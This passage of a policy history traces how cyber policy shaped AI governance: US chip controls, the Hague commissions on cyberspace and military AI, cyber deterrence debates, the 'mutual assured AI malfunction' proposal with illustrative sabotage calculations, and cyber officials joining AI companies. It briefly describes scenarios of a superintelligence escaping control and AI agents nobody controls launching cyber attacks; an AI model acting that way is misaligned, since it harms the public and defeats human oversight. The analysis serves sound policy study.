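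Buchanan's first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, suggests another objection. In it, he advised governments to reassure their rivals by giving something up. Through the chip controls, the United States seeks the largest possible lead in a military technology and asks China to trust that the lead is only for protection. Chinese officials have no more reason to believe this than a defender has to believe that an intruder only came to look around. The controls do have the advantage that the United States announced them openly, so nobody had to guess who was responsible, as they would after a hack.

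Sullivan thought diplomacy could control the danger. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the Biden administration's policy as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to prevent a conflict. In November 2024, two years after the chip rule, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

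## From a commission on cyberspace to a commission on military AI

In September 2025, the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) issued a report in The Hague that asked governments to make it a binding rule that humans control nuclear decisions. Biden and Xi had agreed to keep those decisions in human hands ten months earlier. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, ran the commission's secretariat. HCSS had earlier helped run the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which wrote rules of conduct for governments and companies between 2017 and 2019. Rather than rely on deterrence, both commissions tried to get governments to accept norms, as cyber diplomats had done for years.

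### The cyberspace commission

The first commission grew out of a 2015 intergovernmental conference in The Hague, for which HCSS organized a session on peace and security. According to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), HCSS then brought together the original funders: the Dutch foreign ministry, Microsoft and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes open internet standards. The EastWest Institute, a think tank in New York, joined HCSS in the secretariat. The commission started work in February 2017 under the patronage of the Dutch foreign minister, Bert Koenders. Its other main backers were France's foreign ministry, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and Afilias, a company that managed internet domain names. Estonia, Japan, Switzerland and the think tank GLOBSEC were smaller sponsors.

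The commission's mandate was to propose norms and policies that would make cyberspace more stable. A UN group of government experts had agreed on eleven norms in 2015, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The commission looked for gaps in that list and wrote norms for companies and individuals as well as states.

The commission's 28 members came from 16 countries, including China and Russia. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Latha Reddy, a former deputy national security adviser of India, chaired the commission when it finished. The members included Joseph Nye, Scott Charney of Microsoft, Jeff Moss, who founded the hacker conferences Black Hat and DEF CON, and Uri Rosenthal, a former Dutch foreign minister. HCSS's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace* lists Sigrid Kaag, who later became Dutch foreign minister,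 among the former members.

Diplomats call this mixture of officials, companies, engineers and civil society a "multistakeholder" approach. At a UN summit in 2005, governments had endorsed it for managing the internet, but some still thought security was a matter for governments alone. The commission replied that governments cannot keep cyberspace stable without companies, which design and run most of the networks and are often the first to notice an attack and work out who did it.

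The commission started with urgent problems and wrote a norm for each before working out general principles. It released the norms in stages and asked for comments, commissioned more than twenty studies, and usually met alongside events that diplomats or engineers were already attending. The final report proposed eight norms. The Dutch and French foreign ministers and the head of Singapore's cyber agency launched it in Paris in November 2019, according to HCSS's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*.

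| Proposed norm | Who should follow it |
|---|---|
| Do not damage the public core of the internet | Everyone |
| Do not disrupt the technical systems that elections and referendums depend on | Everyone |
| Do not tamper with products during development or production if this could seriously destabilize cyberspace | Everyone |
| Do not take over the public's devices to build botnets | Everyone |
| Set up open procedures for deciding when to reveal software flaws, and normally reveal them | Governments |
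| Make security a priority, take reasonable steps to avoid serious flaws, and fix them promptly | Makers of important products and services |
| Pass laws or take other measures to ensure basic security precautions | Governments |
| Do not conduct offensive cyber operations privately, even against one's own attackers | Companies and individuals, with governments preventing violations |

### The public core of the internet

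The first norm built on an idea that the Dutch researcher Dennis Broeders put forward in 2015. He argued that the internet has a core that serves everyone and so deserves special protection. The commission asked states and others not to do anything that "intentionally and substantially damages the general availability or integrity" of this core.

The commission's definition of the core includes the equipment that directs data between networks and the naming system that turns a web address into the number of a particular machine. It also includes cables and wireless links, data centers, widely used software, and the cryptographic certificates that let a browser check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued such certificates, and forged hundreds of them. Someone used one to spy on about 300,000 people in Iran as they read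 their email. The Dutch government also relied on DigiNotar and had to replace its own certificates quickly.

The norm covers only intentional damage with a substantial effect on the general population, and the commission acknowledged that governments could support it and still carry out more limited operations. A spy agency could still tap a cable or break into a foreign ministry. The norm therefore does not address the misread intrusions that worried Buchanan in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*.

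Governments took up the idea, though mostly in weaker forms. France put almost the same sentence into the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a 2018 declaration that more than fifty governments endorsed at first. China and Russia did not endorse it, and the United States did so only in 2021. In its Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the European Union gave its cybersecurity agency the job of supporting the security of the public core. In 2021, two UN groups, one open to every member state, adopted consensus reports that expressed concern about threats to the internet's "general availability or integrity", wording that came from the private commission. The groups avoided the term "public core" and dealt with the matter under the existing norms on critical infrastructure. China, Russia and the United States all accepted these reports but took on no new legal duty.

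### The military AI commission

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Fifty-eight states endorsed its call to action. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) also announced a commission to clarify what military AI is, how to develop and use it responsibly, and how to govern it effectively.

HCSS had helped to create the cyberspace commission, but it says on GC REAIM's website that this time it worked at the foreign ministry's request. The ministry was presumably also the main funder, though the evidence is less clear than for the earlier commission. GC REAIM's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), thanks Britain's foreign ministry, the Brookings Institution, the University of Edinburgh's law school and several other institutions for taking part in or supporting the commission's activities,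 without distinguishing funding from other help.

Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission, which had 17 other commissioners and 31 expert advisers. Most were academics. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, several international lawyers, and Michael Horowitz, who had recently worked on military AI at the Pentagon. Some members were serving military officers. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described the role of one adviser, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, as a chance for its army to have a say.

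None of the AI commission's members worked for a leading AI company. Microsoft helped pay for the cyberspace commission and one of its executives was a member, but no comparable company appears among the AI commission's supporters or the organizations that commented on its drafts. The absence is odd because the report includes detailed recommendations for industry, and a few companies build the models that armed forces increasingly want to use.

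The commission met in five regions in 2024 and 2025, starting with discussions hosted by Brookings in Washington around the time of the NATO summit. In early 2025 it invited outsiders to find weaknesses in the draft, an exercise it called "red teaming", a term from the security field. That summer it circulated the text again under a "silent procedure", in which diplomats normally treat a text as accepted unless somebody objects. Ministries from Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain commented, as did the International Committee of the Red Cross.

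The report's main idea is "responsibility by design", which means dealing with law and ethics from the start of a system's development until the armed forces retire it. It recommends that governments base their use of military AI on international law, make particular people responsible at every stage, and test systems thoroughly. It also proposes a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts to help countries that lack their own.

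The most specific of the five core recommendations is a legally binding agreement that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though in the explanation beneath it the commission would accept national declarations as an alternative. The commission also wanted a binding agreement to prevent military AI incidents, based on a 1972 deal between the United States and the Soviet Union. After several accidents in the 1960s, the two navies agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near one another. The commission argued that the deal worked because it addressed one particular way that a war neither side wanted could start.

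Governments received the report politely. When it was presented to diplomats in New York in October 2025, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, recalled that the subject had been fairly new to many states only two years earlier (*Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*, 2025). *Responsible by Design* (2025), the UN disarmament office's page on the event, says she praised the commission's mix of members as a possible model. Commissioners and experts then took part in the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting The Hague, The Netherlands*. The summit's outcome document, published by the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that the participants "take note" of the report, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without endorsing it.

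Support for the summits' own declarations was also slipping. China endorsed the first in 2023 but not the second, which 63 states supported in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the third, and China and the United States did not. Support was broader in the UN General Assembly, which passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024 with 159 votes in favor. It has since adopted another, but neither resolution commits governments to the commission's recommendations.

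### The people and the method

The two final membership lists have no names in common. The nearest to an overlap is Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who served on the cyberspace commission. HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* shows her among the European members of the military AI commission, but she is missing from the list of former commissioners on the same page and from the final report. She probably accepted a seat and left before the commission finished.

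Schaake took her experience of cyber policy to the UN's advisory body on AI, which the World Economic Forum's *Marietje Schaake* lists alongside her work at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Latha Reddy was not on that body, although her background would have suited it. Five people from the military AI commission served on the UN body: commissioners Yi Zeng and Jimena Viveros, and advisers Arisa Ema, Maria Vanina Martinez and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem. The military AI commission therefore had closer personal ties to the UN's work on AI than to its predecessor in The Hague.

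Both times, the same ministry and the same think tank gathered eminent people from several continents, held meetings alongside larger conferences, and produced principles and recommendations that diplomats could take to the UN. The staff were different, but they knew each other's work. Tim Sweijs, the AI commission's scientific adviser, had written a 2020 study of norms in hybrid conflict with Alexander Klimburg and Louk Faesen, who had run the HCSS side of the cyberspace secretariat.

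Cyber policy did not invent this method. The cyberspace commission saw itself as continuing earlier ones, including one on internet governance chaired by the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt. The AI commission took its examples from naval diplomacy, civil aviation and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and borrowed legal language from UN talks on autonomous weapons. But cyber policy had kept the method in use, and HCSS had recently practiced it there. The Dutch brought to military AI a way of getting rivals to talk, which had little to do with the fear of falling behind that shaped the chip controls.

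### Broken norms

Skeptics of voluntary norms can point to December 23, 2015, when Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. On the same day, the UN General Assembly endorsed the eleven cyber norms that a Russian expert had helped write, including one against damaging critical infrastructure.

The cyberspace commission acknowledged that without consequences for violators, norms become "little more than words on paper", and that efforts to enforce them had had limited success. It still thought norms were useful, because a government that has accepted a standard finds it harder to dismiss complaints about breaking it, and other governments have better grounds for responding together. The commission wanted independent organizations to collect and publish evidence of violations, and mentioned the new CyberPeace Institute, one of Hewlett's anchor grantees, as one such effort.

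Later events partly support the reply. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia that May, and the EU said the attack went against expectations of responsible behavior that all UN members, including Russia, had set. The norms made the accusation easier to justify, but they did not prevent the attack, and Russia kept hacking Ukraine.

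Naming violations will be harder with military AI. The victim of a cyber attack usually notices it sooner or later and can investigate. But if an officer approves a program's suggested target without really checking it, the people under attack cannot tell from the explosion whether anyone judged the target carefully. Many of the AI commission's recommendations concern training, testing and internal procedures, which armed forces can neglect without outsiders finding out. The commission also proposed a shared record of AI incidents and asked states to publish their testing standards, but both measures depend on governments reporting their own failures.

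Autonomous weapons may be the first test of whether governments want more than voluntary norms. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a UN conference in Geneva to have experts draft international rules within two years. *The Science Diplomat* reported that they had not decided whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed working toward a nonbinding agreement over five years, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Under a nonbinding text, autonomous weapons would be treated as hacking has been since 2015, with agreed standards but no agreed penalty for ignoring them.

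## Deterrence, from cyber conflict to rival AI projects

The two commissions in The Hague relied on governments to keep to agreed standards. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher restraint. They expected rivals to sabotage any country's project that came close to building an AI far more capable than people, and they wanted governments to turn this danger into a system of deterrence. They named the system after the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, although many of the attacks they envisaged were cyber operations. Cyber policy scholars had by then argued for years about deterrence in computer networks, and some of the best known had concluded that the nuclear comparison was misleading.

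### Nye's four means

Joseph Nye, who served on the cyberspace commission, argued against comparing cyber deterrence to nuclear deterrence in "Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace" (2017). Nye wrote that the United States aims to prevent every nuclear attack. Cyber attacks number in the millions each year and most are trivial, so he thought deterring them was more like deterring crime, which governments can reduce but not end. He thanked Richard Danzig and Michael Sulmeyer, who both later worked on AI, for comments on his drafts.

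Nye defined deterrence as making someone believe that the harm they will suffer from an act outweighs the benefit they can expect. A government can punish hackers with sanctions, indictments or military force as well as hacking of its own. Deterrence by denial includes resilience, because an attack looks less worthwhile if the victim will recover quickly.

He added two means of deterrence that stricter theorists leave out. The first was entanglement, in which an attack would also hurt the attacker. In 2009 Chinese officers urged their government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. A Chinese attack on the American power grid would also hurt China, whereas North Korea, which trades little, has less to lose.

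The second was norms, which deter an attack when it would damage the attacker's reputation. In the 1950s American commanders treated small nuclear weapons as ordinary arms, and the taboo against using them developed over decades. Nye doubted that governments could ban cyber weapons, because a weapon may differ from a harmless program by a single line of code and a country could quickly rebuild a stockpile it had destroyed. He preferred a taboo on attacking certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime.

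His evidence was mixed. After the United States indicted five Chinese officers and threatened sanctions, Xi Jinping agreed in September 2015 that neither government would steal business secrets for commercial advantage. Skeptics said some of the theft continued. In 2016 President Obama warned Russia against interfering in the American election. Officials called the warning a success when the hacking seemed to slow, but critics said the Russians had already got most of what they wanted.

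Nye regarded the objection that he was stretching the concept of deterrence as mainly semantic, but the definition affects whether the theory can be tested. If every reason for restraint counts as deterrence, almost any quiet period will look like a success. Nye acknowledged that it is hard to prove that deterrence caused a particular act of restraint.

### Constant engagement

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett thought that deterrence would not work in cyberspace even if the concept were widened. In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), they argued that a strategy of restraint and reaction does not suit networks in which rivals are in "constant contact". Nuclear deterrence succeeds when no one attacks, but hackers act every day, mostly in ways too minor to justify a war, so a government that waits for a serious attack lets its opponents gain a little at a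 time. Fischerkeller and Harknett wanted the United States to shape what counted as acceptable behavior by operating continuously against its opponents.

Harknett knew this was a minority view. He told an interviewer he was "fighting a paradigm", according to C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017). That fall he debated Nye in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (Harknett and Nye, 2017), an exchange of letters in *International Security*.

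US Cyber Command adopted much of the argument in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement". Schneider and colleagues explain that by 2016 deterrence was plainly not stopping attacks below the level of armed conflict, because opponents had learned to steal secrets and disrupt networks without crossing that line. The command had kept its forces ready to respond to a major attack, but now planned to contest its opponents' operations all the time. General Paul Nakasone, who led it, still hoped to influence opponents' calculations by eventually making it less worthwhile to hack the United States.

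The two camps then moved closer together. Nye (2019) accepted persistent engagement as a useful addition to deterrence. Jon Lindsay had already suggested that deterrence tends to work against the most serious attacks and fail against lesser ones, which could make both sides partly right.

Persistent engagement has not stopped lesser attacks either. In February 2024, US agencies said Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years. In November 2025, the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* still urged governments to go beyond defense and punish attackers through sanctions and the courts.

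### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in their paper "Superintelligence Strategy". They named it after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. By superintelligence they meant AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument has four steps.

1. No great power can tolerate a rival's decisive lead in AI. A rival that controlled a superintelligence could dominate other countries, and one that lost control of it could endanger everybody.
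2. Rivals can see such a project coming, because it requires enormous data centers and because spies can get into the companies involved.
3. Rivals can disrupt it, starting with covert interference and moving on to open cyber attacks and, in the last resort, physical attacks on data centers.
4. Each government knows all this, so none of them tries to take a decisive lead alone.

Hendrycks and his coauthors expected this situation to arise by itself, but thought governments should make it more stable. They wanted rivals to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, agree on a ladder of responses, build data centers far from cities, and eventually inspect one another's facilities. The clearest provocation would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems design their successors without human help. Their strategy also included keeping dangerous AI capabilities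 away from terrorists and strengthening American industry.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are not cyber policy scholars. The Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) identifies Hendrycks as director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt as Google's former chief executive, and Wang as chief executive of Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI companies. Their own account of the idea, in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, begins by comparing a country's attempt to monopolize superintelligence with the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly, which gave way to the stability of mutual assured destruction.

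Under MAIM, however, a government attacks first to stop a project it fears, whereas MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) called the nuclear parallel a teaching device and compared MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. "Superintelligence Strategy" also cites the Stuxnet sabotage. A government following MAIM would enter its rival's networks in peacetime, stay there, and disrupt the rival's work before it became dangerous, which is close to what Fischerkeller and Harknett recommended.

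That resemblance does not show that cyber policy was the source. Governments attacked weapons programs before they could do so by hacking, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The deterrence theory in MAIM came directly from nuclear strategy, and cyber operations supplied some of the methods for carrying it out. Each premise of the argument resembles something cyber scholars had studied, but their doubts about deterrence play little part in it.

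### Whether a lead would be decisive

Cyber specialists had heard before that a new technology could suddenly cripple a great power. Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" began in the 1990s, but the attacks Nye could list by 2017 had only modest effects on national security. That record is a reason to examine claims about superintelligence carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether they are true, because AI could affect every kind of weapon, not only networks.

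Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to domination. The political scientist James Fearon contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He argued that even a country with such AI could not count on destroying or intercepting all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion. He worried more that AI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

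Others doubt that the lead would be large. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that China was only about six months behind the United States and might steal whatever it could not build. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that six months could become an enormous advantage once AI systems did the research themselves. This is the main disagreement about the first premise, and it depends on how fast automated research would progress.

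Karl Mueller, a deterrence specialist at RAND, pointed out in the same collection as Fearon that leaders respond to what they believe about a technology. A government might therefore attack a rival AI project that posed no real threat to its nuclear forces. Buchanan had made the same point about the belief that hackers have the advantage.

### What rivals can see

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed well but cost much less to develop than its American competitors' models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold used this case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) to question MAIM's second premise. Satellites can find a data center but cannot show that the people inside have invented a better algorithm.

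Arnold distinguished two mistakes. In a false positive, American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and recommend sabotage. In a false negative, they might miss a real breakthrough. Both mistakes would be more likely if research were spread over many companies and sites, or if a government used deception to hide its progress.

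Hendrycks and Khoja replied that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it. They also expected inspections and technical checks on chips to supplement spying. They conceded that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but argued that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM.

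Cyber policy raises a further difficulty, because the surveillance meant to make MAIM stable could itself cause alarm. To watch a rival's project closely, a government would probably have to break into its computers. The rival would then face Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma and would also worry, as Arnold mentions, that the intruder was stealing its research. Access to an AI company's network could provide both information and a means of attack, unlike the Cold War satellites that could count missile silos without giving anyone the ability to disable them.

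### When sabotage would pay

A simple calculation, offered purely as an illustration, shows why uncertainty about a rival's progress matters so much. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a government believes that a rival's decisive lead would cost it 100 units. If the rival is close to such a lead, sabotage has a 50 percent chance of preventing it. There is a 40 percent chance that the rival will retaliate and do 50 units of damage, so the expected cost of retaliation is 0.4 × 50, or 20. The expected gain from sabotage is 0.5 × 100, or 50, multiplied by the probability that the rival is close. The government sabotages the project only if that gain is greater than 20.

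| Estimated chance that the rival is close | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 10 | 20 | Hold back |
| 40 percent | 20 | 20 | No clear advantage either way |
| 60 percent | 30 | 20 | Sabotage |

Two agencies could read the same evidence, estimate the chance that a rival's AI project is dangerous at 30 and 50 percent, and give their president opposite advice. The rival may know that its project is harmless, but it does not know which agency the president will believe.

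If there is a 60 percent chance that the rival is close, sabotage has an expected net gain of 10. If the government could first find out whether the rival was close, and attack only if it was, the expected net gain would rise to 0.6 × (50 − 20), or 18. In this example, waiting is therefore better unless the government thinks there is more than about a 44 percent chance that a dangerous project would succeed before the government found out.

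This bears on a disagreement between two other contributors to the 2025 collection. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argued that the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought speed was the problem because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. In the example, faster progress would shorten the period of guessing, but it would also give a worried government less time to check its guess. Kreps's argument therefore depends heavily on the openness she wanted, which governments in a race have reasons to avoid.

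### Attribution and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney listed poor attribution among MAIM's weaknesses, since nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to strike back at. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM does not rely on attribution. A developer who expects to lose a project to sabotage has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur is. This is correct, though limited, and matches Nye's observation that denial does not require identifying anyone.

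However, Hendrycks and Khoja also suggested that early, limited acts of sabotage could tell a rival it had crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage cannot do that reliably, because the rival has to know who was responsible and why, and may at first mistake the sabotage for an ordinary software fault. Nye noted that hackers sometimes leave clues on purpose so that the victim understands the message while the public remains unsure. A government that did this would give up some of its protection against retaliation.

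In the numerical example, if anonymity reduces the chance of retaliation from 40 to 10 percent, the expected loss from retaliation falls from 20 to 5. Sabotage then becomes worthwhile once the estimated chance that the rival is close passes 10 percent. Anonymity therefore makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also makes attacks on harmless projects more likely.

The victim might also blame the wrong country. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million customers' addresses from JPMorgan Chase, until the Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Hendrycks and Khoja noted that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, may have the most reason to attack other countries' projects. If Russia secretly damaged an American project, American officials would probably suspect China first. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an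 exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers after a global cyber attack by AI agents that nobody controlled. They found they needed reliable attribution before they could shape an international response.

### Repair after sabotage

Stuxnet, the precedent that Hendrycks and his coauthors chose, destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges and delayed Iran's uranium enrichment, but it did not persuade Iran to stop. Iran replaced the centrifuges and expanded the program. In June 2025, fifteen years after the worm's discovery, the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

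Wildeford and Delaney expected AI developers to recover too, by rebuilding data centers or moving the work elsewhere. Nye explained that attackers also find it hard to predict how long a cyber attack will last, because defenders repair flaws and some networks recover faster than others. In the numerical example, if the chance that sabotage works falls from 50 to 20 percent, even a government that is certain its rival is close can at best break even.

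Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are unusually vulnerable because their hardware costs billions of dollars, large data centers are difficult to hide or bury, and few companies can make the best chips. A delay might also be enough, since setting a project back six months would remove a country's six-month lead. But the attacker may have to attack again when the project recovers, and would then be conducting a continuous campaign, as Cyber Command does, rather than deterring the project through a threat.

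Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a more basic objection in a 2025 essay. They argued that a developer might as well defy the threat, because it loses its program whether it gives in or is sabotaged. They left out the billions of dollars that the developer would spend before the attack. Losing that money might strongly deter a company, but a government that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds would probably accept the loss. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM would still be useful against such a government, which would have to divert money to protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

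### Escalation

Cyber conflict has seldom escalated, as Lindsay had argued against Buchanan. But governments may have stayed calm because most of the attacks achieved so little. A government would have more reason to escalate if sabotage stopped its country's most important technology project. Wildeford and Delaney cited the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack.

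Even a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh the expected gain from sabotage. Suppose the government in the example puts the damage from such a war at 10,000 units and the chance that sabotage would start one at 1 percent. This adds 100 units to the expected harm, while the expected gain can never exceed 50. The government should then refrain from sabotage however close its rival seems, and a rival that understands this can ignore the threat.

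Wildeford and Delaney also thought MAIM lacked a clear red line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a developer can add computing power a little at a time without taking a step that obviously justifies an attack. In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja pointed out that the United States has never said exactly which attack on its power grid would bring a severe response, yet nobody has used a cyber attack to bring the grid down. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack on the grid is a recognizable event and because, as Nye warned, the absence of an attack does not prove that deterrence worked.

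Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the likelihood of MAIM, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. The figures are personal guesses, and they mainly show that an argument with several plausible steps can still be improbable as a whole.

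The forum post *The jackpot jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM cannot settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no side could do better by changing only its own strategy. That claim is too broad, because the government in the example has good reason to hold back under some estimates and to attack under others. The post's warning about miscalculation is better founded, since small changes in an estimate can reverse the government's decision.

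### Resilience, and what governments have done

RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives, also based on nuclear strategy. Mazarr argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas under MAIM each side would be constantly ready to strike first. He expected superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, without a single moment at which one country could take over. He wanted the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to protect its data centers and prepare society for AI-related disasters.

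*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) made a similar case for an AI industry that could survive an attack and for defenses against AI-enabled weapons. RAND's researchers started from missiles but, as Nye had for networks, recommended making attacks less rewarding by recovering from them.

The practical dispute is over how well to protect AI companies. Mazarr would harden and disperse their facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja warned that extreme protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and Delaney noted that supporters of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity because it would keep rivals from seeing or stopping a dangerous project. Most cyber specialists would find it hard to accept weaker security for that reason. A company cannot easily let Chinese intelligence into its network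 while keeping criminals out, and Hendrycks and his coauthors also want to keep powerful AI out of terrorists' hands.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps and colleagues, looked for a solution in arms control. They argued that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Nye had made a similar argument about cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe proposed that a cartel of leading countries and companies require visible differences between civilian and military AI, such as separate hardware for military systems.

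The Center for AI Safety's campaign organization urged policymakers to implement "Superintelligence Strategy," but no government appears to have announced MAIM as its policy. The chip export controls serve the paper's aim of limiting the spread of AI, but they began more than two years before it came out. Congress has discussed the broader problem partly through its cyber committees. On March 25, 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre testified to the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers.

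In 2026, Mazarr found little sign that either the US or the Chinese government was thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials believed their country was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model, and did not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

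## Cyber officials and agencies in AI companies and AI regulation

On June 2, 2026, President Trump put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to deserve special government attention before release. A former NSA director had joined OpenAI's board two years earlier. By 2026, Anthropic had also hired several former national security officials, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute, and China's internet regulator had been enforcing rules on algorithms for more than four years. All of these moves brought AI closer to cyber policy institutions, but cyber specialists were responsible for only some of them.

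### Four hires at OpenAI and Anthropic

Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA and Cyber Command until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June, along with its safety and security committee, which makes recommendations to the full board on critical decisions (OpenAI, 2024). The company wanted help protecting its supercomputers, its customers' data and the weights of its models. It also wanted to learn how AI could detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, and gave it the power to delay a model's release. That gave Nakasone, whose expertise was in hacking, a say in every other aspect of model safety too.

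Michael Sellitto was director for cybersecurity policy on the National Security Council staff from 2015 to 2018, where he urged other governments to adopt a framework for strategic stability in cyberspace, according to CNAS's *Michael Sellitto*. He then became the first employee of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. By December 2023 he was Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security. SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023), a profile for a Singapore AI conference, describes his job as studying how AI affects national competitiveness and relations between states. He later became head of global affairs, and Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto* gives his title as head of international policy. He also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that build the most capable AI models.

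Tarun Chhabra, one of the White House officials behind the chip controls, is Anthropic's head of national security policy. From 2021 to 2025 he coordinated policy on technology competition with China, including export controls and limits on investment. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* lists no cyber post among his earlier jobs, but his work overlapped with cyber policy on data security and restrictions on foreign communications equipment.

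Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026, after seven months as a trustee of the body that oversees the company's public mission. Anthropic put him in charge of policy and relations with governments worldwide. He had previously been a judge on California's Supreme Court, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and director of Stanford's Hewlett-funded Cyber Initiative.

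| Person | Job at an AI company | Had he made cyber policy in government? |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 | Yes, as head of the NSA and Cyber Command |
| Michael Sellitto | At Anthropic by December 2023, in international policy | Yes, at the National Security Council |
| Tarun Chhabra | Head of national security policy at Anthropic, after leaving the White House in 2025 | No, he worked mainly on China and technology |
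| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Chief global affairs officer at Anthropic from August 2026 | Not as a main job, though he ran a university cyber program |

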